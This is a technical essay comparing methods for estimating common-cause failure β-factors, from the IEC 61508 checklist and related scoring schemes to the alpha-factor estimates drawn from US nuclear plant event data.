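The redundant systems were half a point short of the diverse systems' β of 2%. A rule in the maintenance manual that nobody may relocate redundant cables and other parts is worth one point. Adding this rule to a logic system with 44.5 points lowers β from 5% to 2%, the same reduction that the diverse systems get from an extra 14.5 points. For a 1oo2 pair with the failure rate and test interval of the sensors in the earlier calculation, the PFD would fall from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. One sentence in a manual could not plausibly prevent half of the joint failures. Any table with steps has this problem at its boundaries,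 but this one has only four rows, and β changes by a factor of two or more from one row to the next.

The high S_D of 126 is less valuable than it looks, at least for a system that waits for rare demands. Suppose that each channel of the diverse system with good tests fails dangerously at 10⁻⁶ per hour, and that the self-tests catch 99% of these failures. The rate of common failures is the sum of β times the missed part and β_D times the caught part:

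0.02 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.005 × 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

With a full test once a year, a hidden failure lasts 4,380 hours on average. A failure that the self-tests catch lasts perhaps 8 hours, the repair time that IEC assumes in its own tables. Hidden failures make up only 4% of the common-cause failures but therefore account for 96% of the time lost to them. If β_D were 2% instead of 0.5%, the common-cause part of the PFD would be only about an eighth higher. Good self-tests mainly help by leaving fewer failures hidden, and the failure rates already include this effect before anyone scores the checklist.

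### Which measures earn the most

The table compares some of the measures for logic systems in the 1997 draft. The last column applies to a system with the best self-tests, where Z is 2.

| Measure | X | Y | Points in S | Points in S_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental testing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20 | 40 |
| All separation measures together | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 24 |
| One electronic channel and one relay channel | 7.0 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
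| One electronic channel and one programmable channel | 5.0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Designers with training in common-cause failure | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5 | 9 |
| Maintainers with the same training | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Maintenance by different people at different times | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Separate designers who do not communicate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 4 |

IEC 61508 gives environmental testing 20 points, ten times as many as separate designers. The points depend on whether the system has passed immunity tests against all relevant influences, such as heat, humidity, vibration and electromagnetic interference, to a level specified in recognised standards. There is a reasonable case for this weight, because heat and interference can reach every channel in a room, and a channel that withstands them will not fail along with its neighbour. But manufacturers of industrial safety equipment would normally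 run such tests anyway, so most systems probably start with these 20 points, and the question does little to distinguish between them. Tests on new equipment also can't detect errors introduced later, such as those caused by a technician's faulty gauge.

The low value of separate designers is harder to defend. If one person designs both channels, a mistaken assumption about the process can end up in both. The draft awards 2 points for using separate designers and 5 for giving the designers a course on common-cause failure. IEC gives no reason for the low score, but it may have doubted that separate designers with the same textbooks and specification would make different mistakes. Sensors earn nothing for separate designers, although two sensors that differ in electrical principle or design, for instance because they come from different manufacturers, earn 5.5 points.

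Operation and maintenance also carry relatively little weight. By a rough sort, the questions about maintenance, repair, commissioning, access and feedback from field failures are worth 22 of the 100 points for logic and about 25 for sensors. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, compared the categories in IEC 61508 with historical safety data and found that operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failure on railways, whereas the standard emphasises design. This suggests that a single set of weights will not suit every industry, though it doesn't prove that the weights are wrong for a chemical plant.

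### Where the points came from

According to the 1997 draft, IEC knew of no data on common-cause hardware failures with which to calibrate the method, so it based the tables on "engineering judgement". It adapted the scoring from a 1987 paper by R. A. Humphreys and from the Unified Partial Method, a British refinement of his scheme, and changed it to allow for self-tests.

The points are therefore experts' ratings of how much each measure should help. The final percentages also look like judgement. The β values are 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10%, the usual series of round numbers, and the values for sensors are one step above those for logic. A fit to failure records would be unlikely to produce such a sequence.

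IEC chose a checklist because it seemed better than earlier guidance, which suggested ranges for β and left users to make what IEC calls a "subjective choice" within them. With a checklist, two engineers who give the same answers arrive at the same β, and a reviewer can see which answers led to it. This replaces the user's judgement with the committee's, which improves consistency but not necessarily accuracy.

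Further assumptions lie behind the arithmetic. The method expresses common-cause failures as a share of random hardware failures, and IEC admits that the justification for any direct relationship between the two is "tenuous". It reports that such a correlation has nevertheless been found in practice and suggests two explanations:

- Hardware that fails more often needs more repair, testing and recalibration, and each visit gives a technician another chance to introduce the same error into several channels.
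- Complex systems have more parts that can fail, and people also understand them less well, so design faults are more likely to slip in and to escape the tests.

Both explanations are plausible, and they partly answer the objection that a better sensor does nothing about a plugged tap. If a sensor fails half as often, the technician visits half as often, so some common failures should disappear along with the independent ones. But a fixed β assumes that the common and independent failure rates change in proportion, and neither explanation implies that.

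Like Fleming, IEC assumes that a common cause disables every channel, but it allows that, with three channels, a common cause is slightly less likely to affect all three than to affect two. It also assumes that the self-tests are as trustworthy as the safety function, and warns that developers sometimes treat test routines as having no direct safety role and check them less carefully than the main program. The method covers common-cause failures in hardware but not in software.

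Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that there is no information about the basis on which IEC assigned a value to each question in the 2010 edition. They see this as a practical obstacle as well as a gap in the documentation, because engineers can't extend the list to cover new technology without a way to work out how many points a new question should earn. They propose 33 extra questions, many of them about human factors and programmable controllers, and a different way of scoring the whole list.

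Govardhan Rao adds that the IEC questions reflect the technologies available when the committee wrote the standard. In her view, the resulting values are often conservative, which can lead designers to add unnecessary safety features that make a system more complex and expensive. That concern is reasonable, but the checklist can also give values that are too low, because it never goes above 5% for logic or 10% for sensors, however poor the design.

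### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 is still in development and has not yet replaced the 2010 text. Voting on the final draft of Part 6 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), as does voting on the final draft of Part 2, which contains the hardware requirements (IEC, 2026).

IEC adds two methods of estimating β to Annex D of Part 6, one for redundancy among devices at the level of a printed circuit board and one for complex semiconductors. The 1997 questions were a poor fit for such designs because 7 of the 10 separation points for logic depended on putting channels on separate boards and in separate cabinets. Two channels on one chip can't earn any of those 7 points, whatever else their designers do to separate them.

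IEC (2025) circulated the committee draft for a vote in March 2025, and its contents list shows other changes. Annex D is still informative and still contains the checklist, but sensors and logic now have separate scoring tables. Another table gives β for hidden and detected failures, and one more adjusts β for groups larger than 1oo2. The list includes no table for Z and no clause of worked examples like the one with the misprint. The committee may have simplified the credit for self-tests or moved it into the scoring tables.

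Two new annexes in Part 6 concern the inputs to the calculation. Annex F gives examples of how to count failures of the diagnostic function, which the 1997 method assumed to be reliable enough. Annex G explains how to estimate failure rates (λ) statistically from field experience, with confidence intervals. Engineers still estimate β from checklist points.

The change to Part 2 may matter more. The committee draft of that part (IEC, 2025) adds a new Annex E on common-cause failure analysis and marks it as normative, so a project has to follow it to comply. The older Annex E, on semiconductors, moves to a separate document, IEC 61508-2-1. The new annex has clauses on the method of analysis, system architecture and how common-cause failures propagate through the system. It also has a table of "common cause initiators", which the committee describes as non-exhaustive.

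Under the new edition, engineers would have to search their designs for shared causes but could still choose how to convert the result into a β. In the 1997 checklist, searching for common causes and designing them out was an optional measure worth 3 points. If the new scoring tables still give points for that search, projects will earn them for work that Part 2 already requires.

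## What other scoring schemes allow for diversity and separation

The Annex D checklist descends from a scheme that R. A. Humphreys published in 1987. He chose eight attributes of a system that reduce common-cause failures and had reliability engineers weight them by importance. The analyst grades the system on each attribute from A (poor) to E (ideal), adds the numbers assigned to those grades and divides the total by 51,000 to get β. A higher total therefore indicates a weaker system, the opposite of Annex D.

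*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) gives the numbers for hardware, with small rounding differences from the original. The last column below adds the maximum sensor score from the nearest category in the 1997 draft of Annex D.

| Attribute | A | B | C | D | E | Share of the worst total | Annex D maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator interaction | 3,000 | 721 | 173 | 42 | 10 | 20% | 10 |
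| Separation | 2,400 | 577 | 139 | 33 | 8 | 16% | 10 |
| Redundancy and diversity | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 | 12% | 20 |
| Understanding | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 | 12% | 10 |
| Analysis | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 | 12% | 10 |
| Environmental control | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 | 12% | 10 |
| Safety culture | 1,500 | 360 | 87 | 21 | 5 | 10% | 10 |
| Environmental tests | 1,200 | 288 | 69 | 17 | 4 | 8% | 20 |

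A system with eight As has a β of 30%, and one with eight Es has a β of 0.1%. Hauge and colleagues put the lower limit at 0.01%, which doesn't fit these numbers. Humphreys chose the limits to match shares of dependent failure reported in the literature, so they have some basis in data, but the weights in between are expert judgement.

Each grade adds about a quarter as much to β as the one before, so most of the benefit comes from improving on the worst grade. Raising separation from A to B lowers β by 3.6 percentage points, and raising it from B to E lowers β by another 1.1. A system with an A for operator interaction and Es for everything else still has a β of 6%. By contrast, in the 1997 draft of Annex D, a pair of sensors with no points for procedures and full marks elsewhere scores 90 and gets a β of 2%. Humphreys' scoring is better suited to a hazard like the technician with the faulty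 gauge, who can make both sensors fail even if the pair is excellent in every other respect.

The weights also changed between the older scheme and Annex D. Environmental tests went from the lightest attribute to one of the two heaviest, and operator interaction fell from a fifth of the total to a tenth. Govardhan Rao's finding that operational factors are the main contributors on railways fits the older weights better.

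An alternative scheme from the same year, the partial beta factor method, multiplies scores instead of adding them. The analyst gives each of 19 defences a number between 0 (strong) and 1 (absent), and β is the product. Shorthill and colleagues point out that 18 nearly worthless defences at 0.99 and a single good one at 0.1 give a β of about 8%. If the last defence were as poor as the others, β would be 83%. One strong defence can therefore make up for 18 weak ones, which is hard to believe when the defences address different causes. Adding a defence to the list can also lower β but never raise it.

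### The Unified Partial Method in British reactors

The Unified Partial Method, which Brand proposed in 1996, grades the same eight attributes. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* traces it to the partial beta factor method, while Shorthill and colleagues describe it as a modification of Humphreys' scheme. The shared attributes suggest that it derives from Humphreys' scheme. According to Hauge and colleagues, the method became the standard approach in the British nuclear industry but is little known elsewhere.

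Britain used it because the country's advanced gas-cooled reactors are few and contain many components used nowhere else. Their operators therefore have few joint failures of their own to count and often can't borrow another country's figures. Rowlands and El-Shanawany add in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (2014) that an analyst needs to understand the system but need not be an expert on it.

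They also list several criticisms. The weights came from an analysis of electrical systems and from discussions with engineers, which leaves the method "largely divorced from real operational experience". It treats a continuously running pump like one on standby, and it ignores changes in common-cause failure over time. One study they cite found that the method gave significantly higher common-cause probabilities than a multi-parameter model fitted to plant data. Another, of emergency diesel generators and similar systems, suggested that three of the weights might need adjusting. EDF Energy, which operates the reactors, commissioned a study of whether it could switch to alpha factors.

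### Sliding scales and shorter lists

BETAPLUS, another relative of Annex D, replaces yes-or-no answers with a sliding scale. For each question in Reliability, Maintainability and Risk's *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, the assessor awards anything from 0 to 100% of the maximum in two columns, A and B. These are some of the maximum scores for programmable equipment:

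| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal cables separated at all positions | 15 | 52 |
| Channels on separate circuit boards | 85 | 55 |
| Channels in separate racks | 90 | 60 |
| Channels in separate rooms or buildings | 95 | 65 |
| One electronic and one mechanical or pneumatic channel | 100 | 25 |
| One electronic or programmable channel and one relay channel | 90 | 25 |
| One programmable and one hardwired electronic channel | 70 | 25 |

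An operator who has separated half of the cable runs can claim half of the points, but would get none under Annex D. Partial credit is fairer, but it loses some of the consistency that IEC wanted from a checklist, because two assessors may disagree about what counts as half. The scores for distance also vary surprisingly little. Two circuit boards in one cabinet get 140 points across the two columns and two separate buildings get 160, even though a fire or flood could easily destroy both boards but would have to be very large to reach both buildings.

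Machinery standards instead shortened the list of measures. Govardhan Rao (2024), in *Facilitating β-Factor Estimation for Common Cause Failures of Safety-Related System*, explains that IEC 62061 keeps only some of the measures in IEC 61508 because the others do not apply to machines. Its 2005 edition converts a score out of 100 into a β of 10, 5, 2 or 1%, with boundaries at 35, 65 and 85 points. Hauge and colleagues think it shares a weakness with Annex D, because an engineer usually has to improve several answers before β changes.

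ISO 13849-1, the other main machinery standard, uses its checklist as a pass/fail test. Under the 2015 edition, a redundant design needs 65 points out of 100. Separation is worth 15 points and diversity 20, so two identical channels mounted side by side can still pass if they earn all 65 remaining points.

### Thirty-three more questions

In 2024, Govardhan Rao and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden proposed lengthening the IEC 61508 list from 37 questions to 70. They took the additions from earlier checklists, including Humphreys' scheme, a standard for programmable controllers and a method for space launch vehicles. Seven of the nine questions on training are new. They cover, for example, whether the people who install, inspect and test the system understand common-cause failures. Other questions cover whether the channels use separate data buses and whether the operator has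 more than ten years of experience with the system.

The proposal sorts the questions into ten defence measures and works in three steps:

1. Each "yes" earns one point. A measure with all of its points counts as high support, one with at least half as medium, and one with less than half as low.
2. High support adds 1 to a susceptibility score, medium adds 5 and low adds 10, so the total lies between 10 and 100.
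3. β is that total, divided by 100 and multiplied by a ceiling of 10% for an organisation with a strong safety culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one.

The scores of 1, 5 and 10 and the three ceilings come from the space-launch method, which bases the ceilings on judgement and experience. Govardhan Rao and colleagues criticise IEC for not explaining its points. Their scheme is easier to follow and extend, but nobody fitted its numbers to failure records either. They present this as an advantage for industries without such records, and contrast their scheme with a score table by Park, Park and Lee that uses failure data from a nuclear power plant.

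The worked example concerns three pressure sensors in a 2oo3 arrangement at a company with a strong safety culture. Separation gets high support, seven measures get medium and two get low, so the total is 1 + 35 + 20 = 56 and β is 5.6%. A single "no" among the 15 answers on separation would lower its support to medium and raise β to 6%. Six more "no" answers on separation would not change β any further.

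Two of the rules are questionable. "Not applicable" earns the same point as "yes", so four of the 15 separation points given to the sensors in the example come from questions that the assessors considered irrelevant. The separation list also includes questions about independent manufacturers and separate design groups, which are forms of diversity, so two identical sensors can't earn high support for separation, however far apart they are.

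### One pair under three schemes

For example, two pressure sensors of the same make might be mounted side by side, with their cables in one tray. The operator first separates them as far as the scheme gives credit for, then replaces one with another manufacturer's model that works on a different physical principle. Everything else stays the same.

The following grades are assumptions, chosen to describe roughly the same plant under each scheme. In Humphreys' scheme, separation rises from A to E, diversity rises from A to D, and the other six attributes stay at C. The Annex D example is the pair scored earlier, without its points for separate cables. In the Mälardalen scheme, separation and diversity each rise from low to medium support, the other eight measures stay at medium, and the safety culture is strong.

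| Pair | Humphreys | Annex D, 1997 draft | Mälardalen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, side by side | 9.5% | 5% (46 points) | 6.0% |
| Identical, separated | 4.8% | 5% (56 points) | 5.5% |
| Different principles, separated | 1.3% | 5% (69 points) | 5.0% |

The same two changes reduce β by a factor of seven in Humphreys' scheme and 1.2 in the Mälardalen one. They leave β unchanged in Annex D, where the pair's final score is one point short of the score needed for a β of 2%. With the failure rate and yearly test used earlier, and assuming that both makes fail equally often, the final pair has a PFD of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ at a β of 1.3% and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 5%. The first is in the SIL 4 band and the second in SIL 3, so the choice of scheme affects the result here as much as the engineering does.

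β also depends on the other grades. If the six remaining attributes in Humphreys' scheme were B instead of C, the three values would be 13.5%, 8.8% and 5.3%. Separation and diversity would still remove 8.2 percentage points, because the scheme adds its terms, but β would fall by a factor of only 2.5. In the Mälardalen scheme, rating safety culture as moderate instead of strong would double every value in the column. This has far more influence than separation and diversity together, which could lower β at most from 6.0% to 4.2%, with high support for both.

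### Which failure rate β is a share of

For the last row of the table, we assumed that the two makes fail equally often. Diverse channels seldom do in practice, and when their rates differ, there is no single failure rate for β to be a fraction of. This is why Shorthill and colleagues restrict their model to identical components. In the earlier example, the new sensor fails four times as often as the old one, at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour instead of 10⁻⁶.

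Analysts usually apply β either to the lower of the two rates or to their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The table adds the higher rate for comparison and includes the independent failures of both sensors.

| β applies to | Common rate at β = 5% | PFD at β = 5% | PFD at β = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
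| Geometric mean | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Higher rate | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The original pair of identical sensors had a PFD of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at a β of 5%. If the diverse pair is assigned a β of 2%, its PFD is lower than that under the lower-rate convention but higher under the geometric mean. An engineer could therefore justify buying either pair by choosing the convention.

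The physical argument for the lower rate is that heat severe enough to disable the tougher sensor will usually disable the weaker one too, so the tougher sensor determines how often both fail. Shared events also can't be more frequent than all the failures of the better sensor, and the lower-rate convention always satisfies this limit. At a β of 5%, the geometric mean exceeds the limit once one sensor fails more than 400 times as often as the other, which is unlikely to matter in practice. The geometric mean is attractive because it is more cautious. In the example, it treats shared events as 10% of the better sensor's failures and 2.5% of the worse one's. That caution is sensible if the engineer doesn't know why the new sensor fails so often.

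Nero avoids the choice by giving each channel its own β, but his preprint redefines β as the probability that a channel fails once a common-cause event has occurred, with the channels then failing independently of each other. If both sensors have a β of 5%, they fail together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of such events. A checklist β already describes failures that disable both sensors. An engineer who entered 5% from the checklist for each sensor and used the result as an ordinary β would therefore understate the common-cause term by a factor of 20. Nero names the IEC 61508 checklist as one source for the channel values, so this mistake is easy to make.

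Channels can also share some properties and not others. Suppose that three identical sensors follow one maintenance procedure, but only A and B are in the same room. Shorthill and colleagues use a model by Kančev and Čepin that gives each shared property its own group and its own β. If the procedure accounts for 3% of a sensor's failures and the room for 2%, a 1oo3 arrangement has a common-cause share of 3%, because only the procedure reaches all three. A 2oo3 arrangement has 5%, since it also fails when A and B are lost together. The model therefore credits the separation of sensor C only in the 1oo3 arrangement, where it helps, which a single β for the group can't do. The analyst has to estimate one more number for every shared property, and scale the numbers down if they add up to more than 100%.

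### What diversity costs

All of these schemes give credit for diversity, but none subtracts anything for its drawbacks. Two makes of sensor need two sets of spares and two calibration procedures, and Hauge and colleagues' warning about technicians who rarely handle either device also applies. Unfamiliarity with the devices would appear partly as a higher failure rate, which the checklists don't cover.

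By a rough calculation, if using diverse sensors instead of an identical pair lowers β from 5% to 2%, both sensors could fail about 80% more often without raising the pair's PFD. That is a generous margin, and it favours diversity where the reduction in β is real. If β stays at 5%, as it did for the pair in Annex D, any increase in the failure rate raises the calculated PFD. A less visible risk is that hurried technicians make similar mistakes on both devices, which would raise the failure rate without lowering β.

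How much diversity lowers β probably depends on the equipment. Hauge and colleagues consider diversity important for measuring the level in a vessel whose contents change in density and composition, because a single measuring principle may not work in all conditions. They expect it to help less with valves and pressure transmitters, which work much the same way in every mode of operation. Humphreys' table and the Annex D checklist don't make this distinction, so two pressure transmitters get the same points for diversity as two level gauges.

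## How nuclear risk assessment estimates common-cause failure from events

American nuclear plants have reported equipment failures to central databases for more than four decades, and the reports include enough joint failures for analysts to estimate common-cause parameters by counting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) had no such counts, so it calculated the lowest and highest plausible probabilities of a joint failure and used a value in between.

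### A mean between two bounds

The lower bound assumes that the components fail independently. The upper bound assumes full dependence, so a pair fails whenever its more reliable member does. The study's estimate was the geometric mean of the two bounds.

If two pressure sensors each fail on one demand in 1,000, the bounds on the probability that both fail are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. The geometric mean of these bounds is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which implies that if one sensor has failed, there is a 3.2% probability that the other has too. The arithmetic mean is 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is 16 times higher, and nothing about the sensors favours either mean.

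The procedure also assigns less dependence to more reliable sensors. The implied probability that a second sensor fails, given that the first has failed, is 10% for sensors that fail on one demand in 100 and 1% for those that fail on one in 10,000. Yet a plugged tap or a faulty reference gauge would disable the more reliable sensors just as often. Adding a third sensor lowers the estimate from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, whereas in Fleming's model it would bring almost no improvement.

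Yellin (1976) called the validity of this procedure "extremely weak" in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study*, a review of the study in an economics journal. Stott, Britton and colleagues quote his verdict in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a NASA paper on borrowing nuclear methods for spacecraft, and agree that the numbers needed improvement. Wilson (1976) replied in *Yellin's Review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study* that Yellin had overstated some of his criticisms and that others, though valid, mainly concerned presentation. The objection to the geometric mean is about more than presentation, because the calculation uses no observations of joint failures.

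### Groups and event reports

Methods based on counting followed over the next two decades, and the NRC set them out in its 1998 guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485. The analyst first defines a common-cause component group, a set of components, usually similar, that a single cause could well disable together. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook its analysts use, most groups contain only redundant components within one system. For example, the check valves on the suction side of a set of pumps form one group, and those on the discharge side form another.

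Analysts then search plant reports for joint failures. Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh (1998), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations*, used two American sources covering 1980 to 1995: the reports that operators file with the NRC and an industry database of component failures. They counted an event as a common-cause failure if it met four criteria:

- Two or more components failed or were degraded, including defects that would have caused a failure if a demand had come.
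- The failures fell close enough together to put the safety function in doubt.
- They resulted from a single cause and a single coupling mechanism.
- Each failure lay within the defined boundary of the component.

The last criterion is meant to exclude failures of shared equipment, but in practice some are included. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, point to a cause code for failures that originate in another component, such as a diesel generator that fails because its storage tank is empty. They would extend the generator's boundary to include the tank or record the failure against the tank.

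Two analysts checked each event for Marshall and colleagues, then a risk analyst and finally an outside expert reviewed it. These checks reduce mistakes but can't supply facts missing from a report. Marshall and colleagues list the analysts' interpretation of vague event descriptions as one source of uncertainty in their results.

### Impact vectors

In many events, the number of failed components is unclear. For example, a crew may find one generator failed and the next one only worn. Analysts therefore code each event as an impact vector, which assigns a weight to each possible number of failures. For a pair of components, the vector has one entry for a single failure, F₁, and one for a double failure, F₂. An event that clearly disabled both components has F₁ = 0 and F₂ = 1.

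*Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) lists the six events used in the NRC's 2020 estimates for emergency diesel generators, which power a reactor's safety equipment when the grid fails. Coders gave each generator a degradation value from 0 (sound) to 1 (failed). They also gave each event two weights, one for how certain it was that the failures shared a cause and one for how close together in time they occurred. All six events received the maximum of 1 for both weights.

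In 2008, one of a plant's five diesels failed and the coders gave each of the other four a value of 0.1. To use this event for a plant with two diesels, an analyst asks what would have happened to a pair drawn at random from the five. Of the ten possible pairs, four contain the failed diesel and a degraded one, and both members of such a pair fail with a probability of 0.1. The other six contain two degraded diesels, which both fail with a probability of 0.01. On average,

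F₂ = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.046,

so the event counts as about a twentieth of a double failure. If the coders had judged the four diesels to be half failed and entered 0.5, F₂ would have been 0.35.

The same step converts a 2013 event that disabled two of four diesels. Of the six possible pairs, one loses both members, four lose one and one loses neither, so F₁ is 0.67 and F₂ is 0.17. This assumes that the cause was equally likely to disable any two of the four. If the two failed diesels shared a room or a maintenance crew, this F₂ would be too low for a pair that also shares one.

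Converting an event from a small group to a larger one takes more guesswork. When both diesels at a two-diesel plant fail, analysts can't tell from the record whether the cause would also have affected a third and a fourth. Wishart and colleagues list this conversion, the coding of events and the choice of a prior as three choices that matter more as data become scarce.

### Alpha factors and Greek letters

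Adding up the vectors gives n₁ single failures, n₂ double failures and so on. The alpha factor is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly k components:

α_k = n_k / Σn_j.

For pairs of diesels that stop while running, three joint events from 2006 to 2020 add up to 1.38 double failures. The same records contain 178.7 single failures, so α₂ is 1.38/180.1, or 0.77%. The estimate for diesels that don't start is based on one event, a complete failure of a pair in 2009 that the coders attributed to an inadequate procedure. Giving the shared cause a weight of 0.5 would have halved the estimate.

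Marshall and colleagues prefer alpha factors to the older Multiple Greek Letter model because alpha factors follow directly from sampling events and allow defensible estimates of uncertainty. The Multiple Greek Letter model, like Fleming's, starts from one component's failures. In a group of three, β is the probability that the cause of a component's failure also disables at least one other, and γ is the probability that a cause shared by at least two also disables the third. For a pair, only β remains, and the model reduces to Fleming's. Analysts usually calculate the Greek letters from alpha factors.

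An example in the NRC's handbook shows the effect of the extra parameter. A plant has three diesels, any one of which is enough, and each fails to keep running with a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻². The alpha factors are 1.10% for α₂ and 0.35% for α₃, which correspond to a β of 1.4% and a γ of 24%. The probability that one cause disables all three diesels is then 9.3 × 10⁻⁵. Fleming's model with the same β would give 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, because it assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group. Shared causes still dominate under the lower estimate, since three independent failures contribute only 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

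The NRC also uses alpha factors to grade events that have already happened. If one of the three diesels fails, the calculated probability of losing all three at least partly through a common cause rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.9 × 10⁻³. Operators often respond that they tested the other two diesels and found them working, but the NRC does not accept this as a reason to lower the figure. Its assessment concerns the lapse that led to the failure, such as poor maintenance, and the other diesels would nearly always pass a test even if that lapse had put them at greater risk. Lowering the figure after a successful test would therefore remove a small but important part of the risk from almost every assessment. This argument holds for a lapse that could have affected the other diesels, but the figure of 3.9 × 10⁻³ averages over all recorded causes, including some that could not have spread.

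### What the test schedule changes

An alpha factor is a share of events, while β is a share of one component's failures, so converting one into the other requires care. Suppose the records for a type of sensor that is always installed in pairs contain 95 single failures and 5 double failures. Then α₂ is 5%.

If technicians test both sensors of a pair on the same day, each double failure is one event but two failed sensors. The records then contain 95 + 10 = 105 sensor failures, of which 10 had a shared cause:

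β = 2α₂/(α₁ + 2α₂) = 0.10/1.05 ≈ 9.5%.

If the tests are staggered, technicians test one sensor at a time and check its partner only after finding a failure. A routine test reveals a common-cause failure whichever sensor is due, so such a failure has two chances to appear in each round of tests, while an independent failure of a particular sensor has one. Here, each of the 100 events is a failure of the sensor under test, and 5 of them had a shared cause, so β is 5%.

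For the pair of sensors in the earlier PFD calculation, a β of 9.5% gives a PFD of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, and a β of 5% gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The values differ because the same 100 events imply different failure probabilities depending on how technicians found them, not because staggered tests reveal a common failure sooner.

The 1998 guidelines calculate α_k the same way for both kinds of testing and change only the formula that converts it to a probability. Stott and colleagues object that if staggered tests give a double failure two chances to appear, the analyst should divide n₂ by two before calculating α₂. For the sensors, this gives an α₂ of 2.5/97.5, or 2.6%, which the formula for simultaneous tests converts to a β of 5%. Both methods give the same β as long as the analyst doesn't use the α₂ from one with the formula from the other.

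NASA's Constellation programme let each part of the project choose the formula that matched its own test plan and apply it to generic alpha factors from nuclear plants. Choosing the formula for staggered tests lowered the calculated risk, although a rocket's test plan could not affect how nuclear crews had found the failures behind those factors. In studies that compared two designs, the one with staggered tests therefore looked safer from the start. Stott and colleagues accept that staggering might bring a real benefit, for instance because different people carry out the tests, but the model does not represent it. They recommend the formula for simultaneous tests in every case.

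The effect grows with the size of the group. The NRC's diesel example uses the formula for staggered tests, which suits diesels because crews test them in turn. That formula would understate the probability of a triple failure by a factor of nearly three if it were applied to alpha factors from equipment that crews test together.

The event records do not state how the crews scheduled their tests. For diesels, Degonish infers staggered testing from the plants' operating rules, which require a check of the other diesel within 24 hours of a failure. For pairs that fail while running, this assumption lowers α₂ from 0.91% to 0.57% and β from 1.8% to 1.1%. These values include a prior, described below. His printed joint failure probabilities for the two cases are half what his equation gives, apparently because a factor of two is missing, but their ratio is right. He would treat the NRC's published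 values as coming from simultaneous tests unless an analyst can show otherwise, and would make that exception at least for diesels. This default is cautious because it gives the higher β.

### What the prior adds

With only one or two double failures on record, the simple ratio of double failures to all events is unstable, and with none it is zero. The NRC therefore combines the counts with a prior, a distribution for what analysts expect before looking at the particular component. The generic prior for a pair of components pools data from all kinds of equipment and failure. It has the same effect as adding 22.9 imaginary events, 0.47 of them double failures, so its mean is 2.05%.

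The table applies this prior to Degonish's figures for a pair of diesels.

| Diesels fail to | Single failures | Double failures | α₂ from events alone | α₂ with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 145.4 | 1.00 | 0.68% | 0.87% |
| Take up load and run | 174.6 | 0.17 | 0.10% | 0.32% |
| Keep running | 178.7 | 1.38 | 0.77% | 0.91% |

In the middle row, the prior supplies 0.47 of the 0.64 double failures in the final estimate. Roughly three-quarters of the evidence for joint failure therefore comes from other equipment, including pumps, valves and strainers (the screens that keep debris out of cooling water).

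Ma and colleagues, whose team at Idaho National Laboratory maintains the NRC's event database, found that types of equipment differ too much to share one prior. They built separate priors for five types and compared the results with the generic ones.

| Equipment | Mean of the new prior | Final alpha factors |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps, generators and other equipment | 40–70% lower | 10–70% lower |
| Valves | 20–100% higher | from 20% lower to 100% higher |
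| Strainers | 2–3 times higher | 1.0–1.3 times higher |

Where plants have recorded many failures of a component, the counts outweigh the prior, so the choice of prior barely changes the estimate. For some generators and pumps, though, the new prior lowers the estimate by more than two-thirds with no change in the component's own record. The NRC tells its analysts to use the new values wherever common-cause failure contributes much to an assessment, and plans to add them to its standard plant models in the update scheduled for 2026.

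Both sets of priors draw on events from 1997 to 2015, and the NRC then updates them with events from 2006 to 2020. It therefore counts events from 2006 to 2015 twice, which Bayes' rule does not allow for. All six diesel events fall in those years. They are a small part of the data behind the generic prior, so counting them twice probably distorts the result only slightly, but the distortion should be larger with a prior built from generators alone.

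### A shrinking supply of events

Ma and colleagues count the common-cause events in American commercial reactors. They classify an event as complete if it disabled every component in its group.

| Period | All events | Events per year | Complete events | Complete events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 2.8 |
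| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.5 |

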